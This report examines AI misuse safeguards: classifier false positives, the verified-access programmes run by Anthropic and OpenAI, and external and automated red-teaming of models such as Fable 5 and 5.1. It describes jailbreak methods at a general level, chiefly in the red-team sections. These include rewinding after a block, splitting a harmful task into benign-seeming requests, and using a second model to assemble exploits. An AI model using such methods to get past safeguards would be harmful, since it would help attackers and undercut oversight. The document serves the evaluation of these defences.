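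Professional biologists benefited least. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic illustrated the difficulty with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A classifier that blocked every request about isolating a toxin would also have blocked that work.

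In cybersecurity, the false-positive rate rose before it fell. On 1 July, Anthropic added a classifier in response to a reported bypass, and harmless requests were flagged more often during routine coding and debugging. This happened because the classifier was trained to stop one kind of behaviour that closely resembled ordinary defensive work.

Fable 5.1, released in September, blocked defensive coding significantly less often than Fable 5. Anthropic sampled a broad range of cybersecurity sessions that customers had run on two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model applied Anthropic's policy to identify the purely defensive sessions, and Anthropic then measured how many of them each Fable model's classifiers would block.

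Real traffic has a clear advantage over invented prompts because it reflects what customers do. But the sample came from people using models that already had cyber blocks, so it would miss or underrepresent those who had learned to avoid certain requests or had moved to another company's model. The label "purely defensive" also excludes mixed sessions, such as one where a programmer repairs a flaw and then tries to exploit it to check the repair, and these are among the most likely to trigger a classifier.

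The grader's mistakes could raise or lower the measured false-positive rate. If it labels an attack as defensive, a correct block counts as a false positive. Reflection AI's researchers suspected this had happened with some of their labels. If it labels legitimate work as suspicious, the session is dropped from the sample and any wrongful block goes uncounted. Flaws in the sample affect every model's score, so they matter less for comparing models than for estimating how often a given user will be blocked.

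Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, but on defensive searches for flaws it did about as well as Opus 5 had at launch. So compared with Opus 5, the extra blocking mostly affected everyday work such as secure coding, patching and incident response. Anthropic attributes the extra blocking to Fable 5.1's greater cyber ability.

Cyber blocks then fell by about 60% with Fable 5.2, according to Pogorelec. In the million-exchange example, the same percentage fall in wrongful blocks would reduce them from 500 to 200. Harmless requests would still account for two-thirds of all blocks, down from about five-sixths.

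### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Some legitimate work looks identical to an attack, so a more precise classifier can't help the people who do it. Developers therefore check who users are and loosen the safeguards for those they approve.

Anthropic's scheme began as a free programme for its Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access. In October 2026 the company divided it into three tiers and added Mythos. Verified users therefore don't get Fable with the classifiers switched off. They get other Claude models, including Mythos, with safeguards adjusted to their tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

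| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Penetration testing, exploit development, imitating real attackers | Testing critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
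| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Defense Access unlocks some work that Anthropic did not intend to block. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 puts reverse engineering malware in the benign tier, but the classifiers on the public models may interrupt malware analysis, so the programme advertises it as one of its uses. Verification compensates for the classifiers' imprecision for these users, while for penetration testers it lifts a restriction that Anthropic imposed on purpose.

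Individuals can apply for Defense Access from any paid plan with a government photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to companies, qualify. They can't move up to Red Team Access, so they can get help checking that a flaw is real, but not help developing an exploit, which is reserved for organisations. A user may need little further work in the same session to turn a convincing demonstration into a working exploit.

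Red Team Access requires more evidence. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. An in-house team has to document its organisation's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That confirmation matters because verifying a company's identity doesn't prove it has permission to attack a particular target.

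Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or the networks that transfer money between banks; operating a power grid isn't enough. They must also explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

Even for approved users, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose in every tier. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email from the month before Anthropic introduced the tiers, limits the exemption to the uses in the customer's application. It adds that command-and-control infrastructure, which attackers use to direct compromised machines, remains blocked.

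Approved users may also continue to see wrongful blocks, which Anthropic says it is working to reduce. Some apparent mistakes occur because the approval doesn't apply where the user is working. On several products, an administrator must assign the programme to a workspace or role before approval takes effect, so a verified penetration tester in the wrong workspace gets the standard safeguards. Anyone measuring false positives among verified users should check for this first.

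### Who stays outside

According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page (2026), the company might turn down an organisation whose main business is not defensive or whose activities it cannot confirm. Anthropic also considers the legal environment, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

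These criteria could exclude capable defenders. A security team might be refused because its government can demand access, even if it does the same work as a team elsewhere. The refusal guards against government access, a threat that identity checks can't detect because the applicant may be honest.

The basic exemption covers an organisation's own code and systems, plus independent bug bounty research, but client work needs another approval. A penetration testing firm, which tests other companies' systems, normally has to register that work as a managed service. Its staff may use Claude, but customers may receive only finished work that staff have reviewed, and may never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic now also accepts applications for some defensive products in which customers can't direct the model, but not for products that let customers prompt it.

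### Biologists and the life sciences programme

The cyber exemption leaves the biology safeguards in place. A hospital with both a security team and a virology laboratory would need separate approval for each kind of work.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards. It serves those whose research questions still triggered Fable's classifier after the August update. Vetted biologists could get Mythos 5.1 through this programme when the model launched in September, but the cyber programme did not include it until October.

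When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had planned to give selected biologists access with no safeguards. More permissive safeguards would still block some requests. For example, an adjusted classifier can let a vaccine researcher ask about growing a virus while blocking help with a known weapon.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 it announced plans to extend this to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who pass verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who may use their most sensitive abilities. At the time, Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, but by October it too was letting individuals apply for its strongest cyber models.

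Members may use OpenAI's tools for authorised defensive work such as analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real and checking that a patch works, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI has also tightened its restrictions on organisations and jurisdictions it considers high risk.

OpenAI also trained separate models for these users. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive security that refuses legitimate security work less often than the standard model. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* announced a limited preview of its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

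Fine-tuning can reduce false positives caused by the model's own refusals, which loosening the classifier doesn't affect. A model that has learned to decline exploit work will still decline it when the separate classifier is switched off. The drawback is that fine-tuning makes the model itself more permissive, so a stolen copy of its weights would already be more likely to help an attacker.

### When a verified account falls into the wrong hands

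An exemption turns an ordinary account into something worth stealing. Suppose that 5,000 people have verified accounts and that each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being taken over. The chance that attackers take over at least one is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%

If stronger login protection cut the risk per account to 0.01%, the result would be about 39%. The starting figures are invented, but they show why a large programme can't rely on vetting alone. Even if every applicant is honest, criminals might still take over one of their accounts.

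Both companies are therefore tightening their login requirements. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme have needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Those without one can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access from 15 December. On the same date it will stop accepting long-lived API keys, which work like passwords for software and which programmers can accidentally publish.

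For Red Team Access, organisations must also declare that they run background checks, control the devices their testers use and restrict outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Anthropic can enforce some rules directly. For example, every workspace in its developer console loses access if an organisation exceeds its user limit. For other rules, including the background checks, Anthropic relies on the organisation's word.

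None of these measures stops an approved employee from misusing their own account. Anthropic relies on monitoring to detect such misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Monitoring matters more for verified users than for the public because the real-time classifiers allow verified users to carry out the high-risk tasks. A reviewer who sees a red team member write an exploit has no reason for alarm unless the target or the wider pattern of activity looks wrong.

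For this reason the programme normally requires data retention, and human reviewers must be able to examine automated safety flags. But organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it when they use the programme internally. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support human review of the flags, and Anthropic currently admits only exempt organisations on Bedrock. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. Until that option is available, Anthropic would have no stored conversations to investigate if someone misused an exempt account.

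## Testing by external red teams, bug bounties and automated attackers

Developers usually measure recall and false positives on examples collected in advance, but a real attacker who is blocked changes the request and tries again. To test a system against this, developers use red teams, which are people or programs that attack it, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Some red teamers are contractors or government testers. Others enter a bug bounty, in which the developer rewards outsiders for any bypass they find. Language models can also carry out the attacks.

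The outcome of such a test depends so much on its rules that similar safeguards can look almost unbreakable in one test and fail within hours in another, as happened with the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.

### How the rules shape the result

When a tester fails to get an exploit from a safeguarded model, the safeguards may have blocked it or the model may not have been capable of producing it. To make a lack of capability less likely as the explanation, Anthropic built offensive tasks for Fable 5 that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. The tasks include exploiting flaws, developing ransomware and worms, and compromising a target system, and they vary in length from a few actions to a long session.

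The model's ability still matters, because the success rate in a red-team test is a product:

success rate = chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model then completes the task

If the model can do a task half the time, a bypass that always works will appear to work half the time. Testing with easy tasks reduces this problem, but a bypass that unlocks an easy task gives an attacker little beyond what Opus 4.6, which had no blocking cyber safeguards, would have given anyway. Easy tasks also leave out the expert-level exploits that led Anthropic to put classifiers on Fable 5.

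The tester's level of access matters at least as much. With API access, a tester can automate thousands of attempts. A tester who is notified of blocks can see which request triggered one. If they can return the conversation to the point before the block, they can try a different approach without starting again.

Rewinding helps most on long tasks. Suppose that a task has ten steps and that the classifier blocks each attempt at a step with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. A tester who can't rewind has to get through all ten steps at the first try, while one who can rewind might try each step up to five times:

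without rewinding: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

with rewinding: (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 73%

The classifier is equally good whether or not testers can rewind and retry. Real retries are not independent, since a classifier that recognises a forbidden step will often recognise the next version of it too. Even so, a test without rewinding can make a system look far stronger than it is.

Testers don't always attack the product that customers get. In the public bounty for Fable 5's safeguards, they attacked Opus 4.8, protected by the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data. But a probe reads the activations of one model, so the probe for Opus 4.8 can make different mistakes from the one for Fable 5. The two models may also differ in which requests they refuse without help from the safeguards. Testing a stand-in can therefore make the real system look stronger or weaker than it is.

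Hours of testing are easier to compare than numbers of attempts, but how the hours are divided among testers also matters. To develop a bypass, a tester finds a small weakness and then spends days building on it until it works reliably. One team can do this in 100 hours, but a hundred people working for an hour each will mostly repeat one another's early work.

If a bounty pays only for success, testers have less reason to continue when the system is harder to break. A tester who estimates a 1% chance of winning $25,000 has an expected reward of $250, which a skilled security tester could earn in a few hours of ordinary work. If most participants leave for that reason, the lack of later successes is weak evidence that the system is secure. Paying by the hour avoids this problem, but the developer then has to choose whom to hire.

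Testers also have to define success, which could mean one useful answer, several harmful steps, a complete attack, or a single method that works on most tasks. In the Fable 5 bounties, participants could use other AI models as tools, but an attempt counted only if the tested model did all the key intellectual work. Without that rule, a participant could have another model write the exploit and attribute it to Claude. The rule also excludes attacks in which Claude does only part of the important work, and these were the hardest to judge in later tests.

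### Biology and chemistry tests

The first large public tests of these classifiers concerned weapons. In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Their goal was a single jailbreak that would draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be a usable product.

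In February 2025, Anthropic put a more practical version online for about a week and invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. More than 300 people took part, for an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight questions, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The two tests were roughly equal in length but had opposite results. A likely reason is the difference in false-positive rates, since a classifier that blocks a lot of harmless chemistry gives an attacker fewer ways to disguise a harmful question.

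Cunningham and colleagues later reported 1,700 hours of red-teaming on Constitutional Classifiers++, with about 198,000 attempts. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This was a better result than the public demo's, but the testers spent less than half as many hours as the demo's participants. The system also refused far fewer harmless requests than the 2025 prototype.

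OpenAI ran biology bounties for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025. It offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of its safety questions, and a smaller prize for getting all ten answered with several jailbreaks. OpenAI selected the participants and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. The size of a prize is poor evidence of a system's security unless the developer also publishes how many people tried, for how long and what they found.

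### The Fable 5 bounties

Anthropic ran two bounties for Fable 5's cyber safeguards with Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming competitions. Participants in both used a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They could write the model's standing instructions, add tools and send several prompts in one attempt.

The public bounty ran on the Opus 4.8 stand-in and had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, four days before launch. Anthropic believes this represents on the order of 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two people or teams found task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks with more obvious legitimate uses. Each jailbreak needed work that applied only to its task.

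If the estimate of 1,000 hours is right, the 100,000 attempts took an average of 36 seconds each. Many were therefore probably quick variations on an earlier prompt, and the number of attempts is weaker evidence about the safeguards than the number of hours.

The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. That was too few to show whether Fable 5 was as robust as the stand-in used in the public bounty. At the public bounty's success rate, 2,000 submissions would have produced 0.04 successes on average. Even if Fable 5 had been ten times easier to break, the average would have been 0.4, and zero would still have been the most likely result.

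Anthropic acknowledges several limits. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind after a block. Both restrictions favoured the safeguards. The private bounty was brief and open only to verified participants, which reduced the number of attempts. The defences in the public bounty were similar to Fable 5's but used different probes.

The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic continued it as an engagement with hourly pay, partly to keep the participants interested. Hourly pay should produce better evidence than the bounty did, since testers can spend a week on an idea that may fail.

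### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute received the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and could test them as it liked. It combined manual and automated jailbreaking with probing by cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, its red team developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive work, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

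After about two more days, the testers had extended the jailbreak to agentic work, where it sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks, but they were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

The institute described these results as interim and the testing period as compressed. It also had to adapt its methods considerably for long agentic tasks, which it had not tested in this way before. For these reasons, it warned against using the time and effort involved to judge how robust Fable 5 is compared with other systems.

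The result is compatible with the bounty's, because the institute counted single answers and partial progress, while the bounty required a completed task. The institute's experts could also develop one attack over several days. The result doesn't show how much the answers would have helped an attacker, since a general explanation of a class of flaw and a working exploit for a particular server could both be answers to questions about exploitation.

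Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Whether they met this standard depends on whether it covers single questions or only complete long tasks. Attackers got useful answers to single questions within a few hours, but had not completed a long task by the time the institute reported. Anthropic never expected the classifiers to be perfect, and promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

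The institute had not finished testing, so its interim report gives a lower bound on what it could achieve against Fable 5. Three days after launch, the US government acted on a report showing that Amazon researchers had also bypassed the safeguards, as Anthropic later confirmed.

### The contractors' results on Fable 5

Anthropic gave several companies example tasks that it wanted the safeguards to block. The companies mostly tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

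Trajectory Labs had the most success. It found one strategy that let it use the safeguarded model to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed this strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the version that Anthropic launched. Trajectory Labs also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but none of them worked on other tasks.

Opus 4.8, the stand-in, seldom produced a working exploit in Anthropic's own Firefox test even without the additional safeguards, so a tester who got past the classifiers could still fail repeatedly because the model wasn't good enough. An equally good bypass would have been much more productive against Fable 5, whose underlying model succeeded ten times as often. Anthropic doesn't report whether Trajectory Labs tried the strategy on Fable 5.

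The company then spent about five more days trying to turn a published attack technique into a universal jailbreak. It failed, but the technique got the model to answer some individual questions and make limited progress on agentic tasks. The UK institute found similar results in its first few days.

10a Labs, which had about 20 hours, tried established jailbreaking techniques on a ransomware task without success. ALICE, also a security company, could not get Opus 4.8 to complete any of the tasks, though it found that the classifiers blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently. Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 public jailbreaks on single requests and recorded no harmful answers.

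The testers who spent several days developing an attack made at least some progress, while those who spent less time or relied on established techniques made none. There were few testers, and they differed in skill and in the tasks they tried, so effort may not explain the difference. Still, the results suggest that a short test with well-known attacks will miss weaknesses that a persistent team can find.

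### The automated attacker

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that it had not trained to refuse. In each run, the attacker tries to get a safeguarded model to complete one of the shorter cyber tasks. It has up to 400 turns and can rewind or reset the conversation after a block, so it can split a task into smaller pieces as a human attacker might.

| Target | Safeguards | Tasks completed |
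|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No blocking cyber safeguards | More than half |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Default | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Default | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5 | New classifiers | 5% |

This is the most useful comparison in Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 tests, because the attacker, the tasks and the limit on turns stayed the same while the target changed. The attacker completed most of the tasks on the older models, so incompetence can't explain its 5% success rate on Fable 5. Nearly all of the fall must come from Fable 5's stronger defences. The attacker completed about 91% fewer tasks on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8.

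Anthropic does not consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses. It is still trying to reduce the percentage.

Other attackers may do better, because Anthropic had already trained the classifiers on attacks from its internal automated red teams. If the attacks in the test resembled those in the training data, the classifiers had an advantage that they would not have against other attackers. The test also covered only short tasks, and the attacking model was weaker than its target.

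### Later tests on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1

After testing Fable 5, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs tested Claude Opus 5 and then Fable 5.1 using the same example tasks. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

| Tester | Fable 5 safeguards, mostly on Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Two efforts of about five days; a Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks | About 100 hours; one task | About 74 hours; no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
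| 10a Labs | About 20 hours; no successes | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker; no successes | Over 6,700 prompts; nothing usable in an attack |
| Gray Swan's attacker | Not reported | 150 attempts per task; no successes | No working exploits; useful answers to 2 of 200 questions |

In the first row, the safeguards seem to have improved with each release, but Trajectory Labs also spent less time on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5. Reusing the tasks makes the versions easier to compare and lets the testers build on what they have learned. It also gives Anthropic time to fix weaknesses on those tasks, which could raise the scores without making the system equally robust elsewhere.

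The Opus 5 tests used an earlier snapshot of the model. Anthropic is confident that the results are representative of the final model because its safeguards generally work the same way across snapshots. Trajectory Labs completed one task, using prompting specific to that task, and Anthropic does not expect this prompting to transfer easily to other tasks.

Anthropic's own automated attacker now works on tasks such as encrypting a victim's files, contacting a server that the attacker controls, copying out data, exploiting known flaws in real software, and making a program that copies itself. Each task runs in an isolated environment, where an automatic check determines whether the attack worked. A language model therefore doesn't have to judge whether an answer looks harmful, which is a frequent source of error in other tests.

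Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic improved the isolation, removed two tasks that no longer worked and added seven. It also upgraded the model that looks for runs in which the attacker cheated, and settled on eight runs per target. These changes mean the original 5% can't be compared with new results, so Anthropic ran the attacker again on Fable 5, Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

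### Eleven candidate breaks

Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1. Each task required reproducing an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. The company reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks, and Anthropic reviewed the transcripts.

In one of the 11, Fable 5.1 had found a flaw and repaired it, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other 10, the testers had split a task into defensive or educational requests, each of which the policy also permits, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. When testers stated the aim, the safeguards blocked the request.

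Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. In three of them, the second model assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had written. The fourth involved Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 in widely used logging software. In that session, Fable 5.1 did more of the assembly, and the second model supplied the part that directed the attack at the target.

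The testers succeeded zero times if success means that Fable 5.1 produced the exploit by itself, and four times if it means that they ended up with an exploit Fable 5.1 helped them build. A criminal would care about the second number, provided that Fable 5.1's help made the work easier.

Anthropic argues that it didn't, because the second model supplied the critical steps in every case, the testers had to do a great deal of work by hand, and the approaches applied only to those tasks. Anthropic also expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. This is plausible for flaws as well documented as Log4Shell, for which exploits have been public for years, but it is not a reported result. Trajectory Labs could test it by giving the same people the same tasks and the same amount of time with only the weaker model. If they produced four exploits again, that would mean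 Fable 5.1 had added nothing.

Such a comparison would be worth making, because the policy permitted every request and better recall would not have prevented these four exploits.

10a Labs found Fable 5.1 consistently restrictive on cyber tasks. Gray Swan wrote its own tasks, so its results are more informative about borderline cases. Its automated attacker, Shade, has learned from a wide range of red-teaming strategies, including ones that people used in the company's public competitions. Gray Swan can therefore test later models with strategies from a bounty that has ended.

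Gray Swan first gave Shade 24 scenarios, each with one file of code containing a known flaw. Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which the policy allows, but it got no working exploits. The boundary between demonstrating a flaw and exploiting it is the most important one now that Anthropic lets Fable search source code, and the classifiers enforced it on these small examples.

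Gray Swan then used Shade to try to extract information through conversation, on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. The UK institute had obtained answers of this general kind from Fable 5 within hours, so either the safeguards had improved since then or the institute's experts were better than Shade at extracting information. The two tests used different questions, and only a new attempt by the institute could show which explanation is right.

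### The newest models

The most recent releases have less published red-team evidence. For Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, Anthropic reports that the cyber safeguards are about as robust as Fable 5.1's and that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the most serious kind in its grading system. It also temporarily gave the model a wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's abilities. A wider margin should make the system harder to bypass by blocking more harmless work, so the comparison with Fable 5.1 partly reflects how much of that work each system blocks.

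*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable's safeguards in cybersecurity and biology as strong. Pogorelec reported that Anthropic considers them as robust as the previous version's, even though they block much less. Readers can't check that judgement without the kind of detail Anthropic gave for Fable 5.1, such as the hours of testing and the number of completed tasks. The Fable 5.1 results don't necessarily apply to a classifier that lets more requests through.

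OpenAI relies heavily on automated red-teaming. It reports that intensive automated attacks on its safeguards uncovered universal jailbreaks, and that it improved the system's coverage of them for GPT-5.6. A developer with full access to its own system may find such jailbreaks before anyone outside does.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with internal and external jailbreak attempts, a regression test that repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked, and new rounds using its latest automated attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer sessions. A regression test can confirm that earlier fixes still work, but a system that passes can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks that nobody has recorded.

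OpenAI's refusal figures for Astra leave out the classifiers, so they can't be compared with the 5% success rate on Fable 5. OpenAI also says that Astra's safeguards are better at using context from several conversations. This bears directly on Trajectory Labs' findings, because a classifier would need that context to notice a task that someone has split across conversations.

### How independent the testers are

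Anthropic describes Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs as contracted testers. A contractor that hopes for more work has some reason to avoid embarrassing its client, but it also has a reason to find weaknesses, since a red team that never finds any is not worth hiring. Payment evidently did not stop Trajectory Labs from reporting 11 candidate breaks on Fable 5.1. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body and does not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it does depend on Anthropic for early access.

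The choice of tasks may matter more than the money. Anthropic gave its contractors examples of what it wanted to block. A successful attack therefore counts as a failure of the defences under the policy, and results are easier to compare between models. But Anthropic also had these tasks in mind when it built the defences. An attacker can choose others, such as tasks near the edge of the policy, where ALICE found the blocking inconsistent. The UK institute and Gray Swan chose their own tests, and both obtained at least some useful answers.

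The developer can also control how the findings are judged after testing. Trajectory Labs called its findings candidate breaks, and Anthropic decided that the policy permitted the requests behind them. The explanation is detailed enough for a reader to disagree with it, which is much better than only stating that the testers found nothing. But the company that judged whether the safeguards had failed also wrote the policy and sells the model.

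Anthropic summarised its contractors' work in its system cards, but printed the UK institute's statement on Fable 5 in the institute's own words, including the bypass found within hours. The institute has also tested OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on that work. A tester that works with several developers can notice when one has a weaker system, although the institute cautions against comparing its results across systems.

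METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed the terms of its evaluation of whether Claude Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. Its summary states that the agreement was unpaid and that METR had ten business days of API access. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation did not test the misuse classifiers, but the same details would be useful beside every red-team result.

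Some testers publish their own reports, as SecureBio did for OpenAI's models. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra included the fault in the model's refusal training. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, June 2026) describes tests by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin. The institute used HackAgent, its own open-source toolkit, in which one model attacks another with a chosen jailbreak algorithm. The software scores the responses and records every attempt.

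The toolkit is public, so other laboratories can repeat this kind of test, which they can't do with Anthropic's internal attacker. It also makes sense to test Opus 4.8 alongside Fable 5, since Fable passes many blocked requests to Opus. Automated scoring can count a response as a success because it sounds dangerous, even if it isn't useful, so someone with the relevant expertise should check at least the apparent successes.

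## What a zero-compliance result can and cannot establish

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic gave the final version of its cyber safeguards to an outside partner for open-ended testing. According to Anthropic's system card, the model "complied with 0% of harmful single-turn requests" about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. In a single-turn test, the tester sends one message and grades one answer. The rate was zero with or without any of 30 public jailbreaks. The partner also found Fable 5's safeguards more robust than those of any other model it tested, including Opus 4.8.

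A test in which the safeguarded model gives harmful help on none of the requests tried is a zero-compliance result. Anthropic repeated this one in its launch post. Neither document names the partner or gives:

- the number of requests, or how they were split among the three subjects
- the 30 jailbreaks, or whether the partner tried each one on every request
- the rule for deciding that an answer was harmful, or who applied it
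- the scores of the other models

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues more broadly that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, found similar limitations in the cards it reviewed from OpenAI and Google.

### How a public jailbreak suite works

A public jailbreak suite is a collection of published techniques that a tester applies to a fixed list of harmful requests. Software applies each technique to each request, sends the resulting prompts to the model and records the answers. With 30 techniques and 100 requests, the software sends 3,000 prompts, plus the 100 original requests for comparison.

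The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran a test of this kind on Fable 5. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) extends the institute's June study to Fable 5.1 and regrades the earlier answers. The institute used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity. It put each request through six fixed templates, each of which applies the same disguise or reframing to every request, producing 46,956 prompts.

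Fable 5 gave harmful answers to 17 of these prompts (0.04%), none of them in the cybersecurity category. Judging by the published percentages, that category has about 730 requests, or about 4,400 prompts across the six templates. This makes the partner's result more believable, although six templates are far fewer than 30 jailbreaks.

### Who decides what counts as compliance

An answer can be an outright refusal, a general explanation of the subject, one useful step or complete instructions. A grader who counts any useful detail as harmful will find more compliance than one who counts only instructions that would work.

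Language models often do this grading, and they disagree. In the Italian study, an automated scorer first flagged possible successes, and five models from different companies then graded the same 6,840 flagged answers. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. The study counted an answer as harmful if at least four of the five models agreed. On the two kinds of attack that the institute ran on all its target models, this rule gave Fable 5 a harmful-answer rate of 2.72%. The rate would have been 4.45% if one grader's vote had been enough, and 0.82% if all five had needed to agree.

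Franco's June version used three graders and a majority vote. Under that rule, the strongest attack succeeded against Fable 5 in 6.10% of attempts. Regrading the same attempts with five models reduced this to 5.02%.

Fixed templates had zero successes in cybersecurity with both sets of graders. But the graders saw only answers that the first scorer had flagged. If the scorer missed a harmful answer, the study counted it as harmless, and regrading could not correct the mistake. A zero is especially vulnerable to this error because regrading can only remove successes.

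A grader that reads only the first lines of a harmful answer can mistake it for a refusal. In a sample of confirmed cases that Franco read, about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and usually went on to supply what the user had asked for. Anthropic similarly reports that Fable 5.1, without its production safeguards, sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave related practical details. Anthropic counts many such answers as harmful so that it can see a wider range of failures.

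The partner's zero-compliance result also covers only three cyber subjects. Anthropic's own single-turn test covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. In that test, Fable 5 with its classifiers on and no system prompt gave harmful answers to about 3% of the harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak.

### The arithmetic of zero

Suppose that each prompt has the same probability p of getting a harmful answer, independently of the others. The probability of no harmful answers in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a zero would happen only 5% of the time:

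(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper bound | Harmful answers per 100,000 prompts at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 9,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 3,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 |

Anthropic did not publish the sample size for the partner's test, so any of these rows could describe it. For comparison, Gray Swan's automated attacker put 100 harmful questions to Fable 5.1 and got no useful answers, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the compliance rate.

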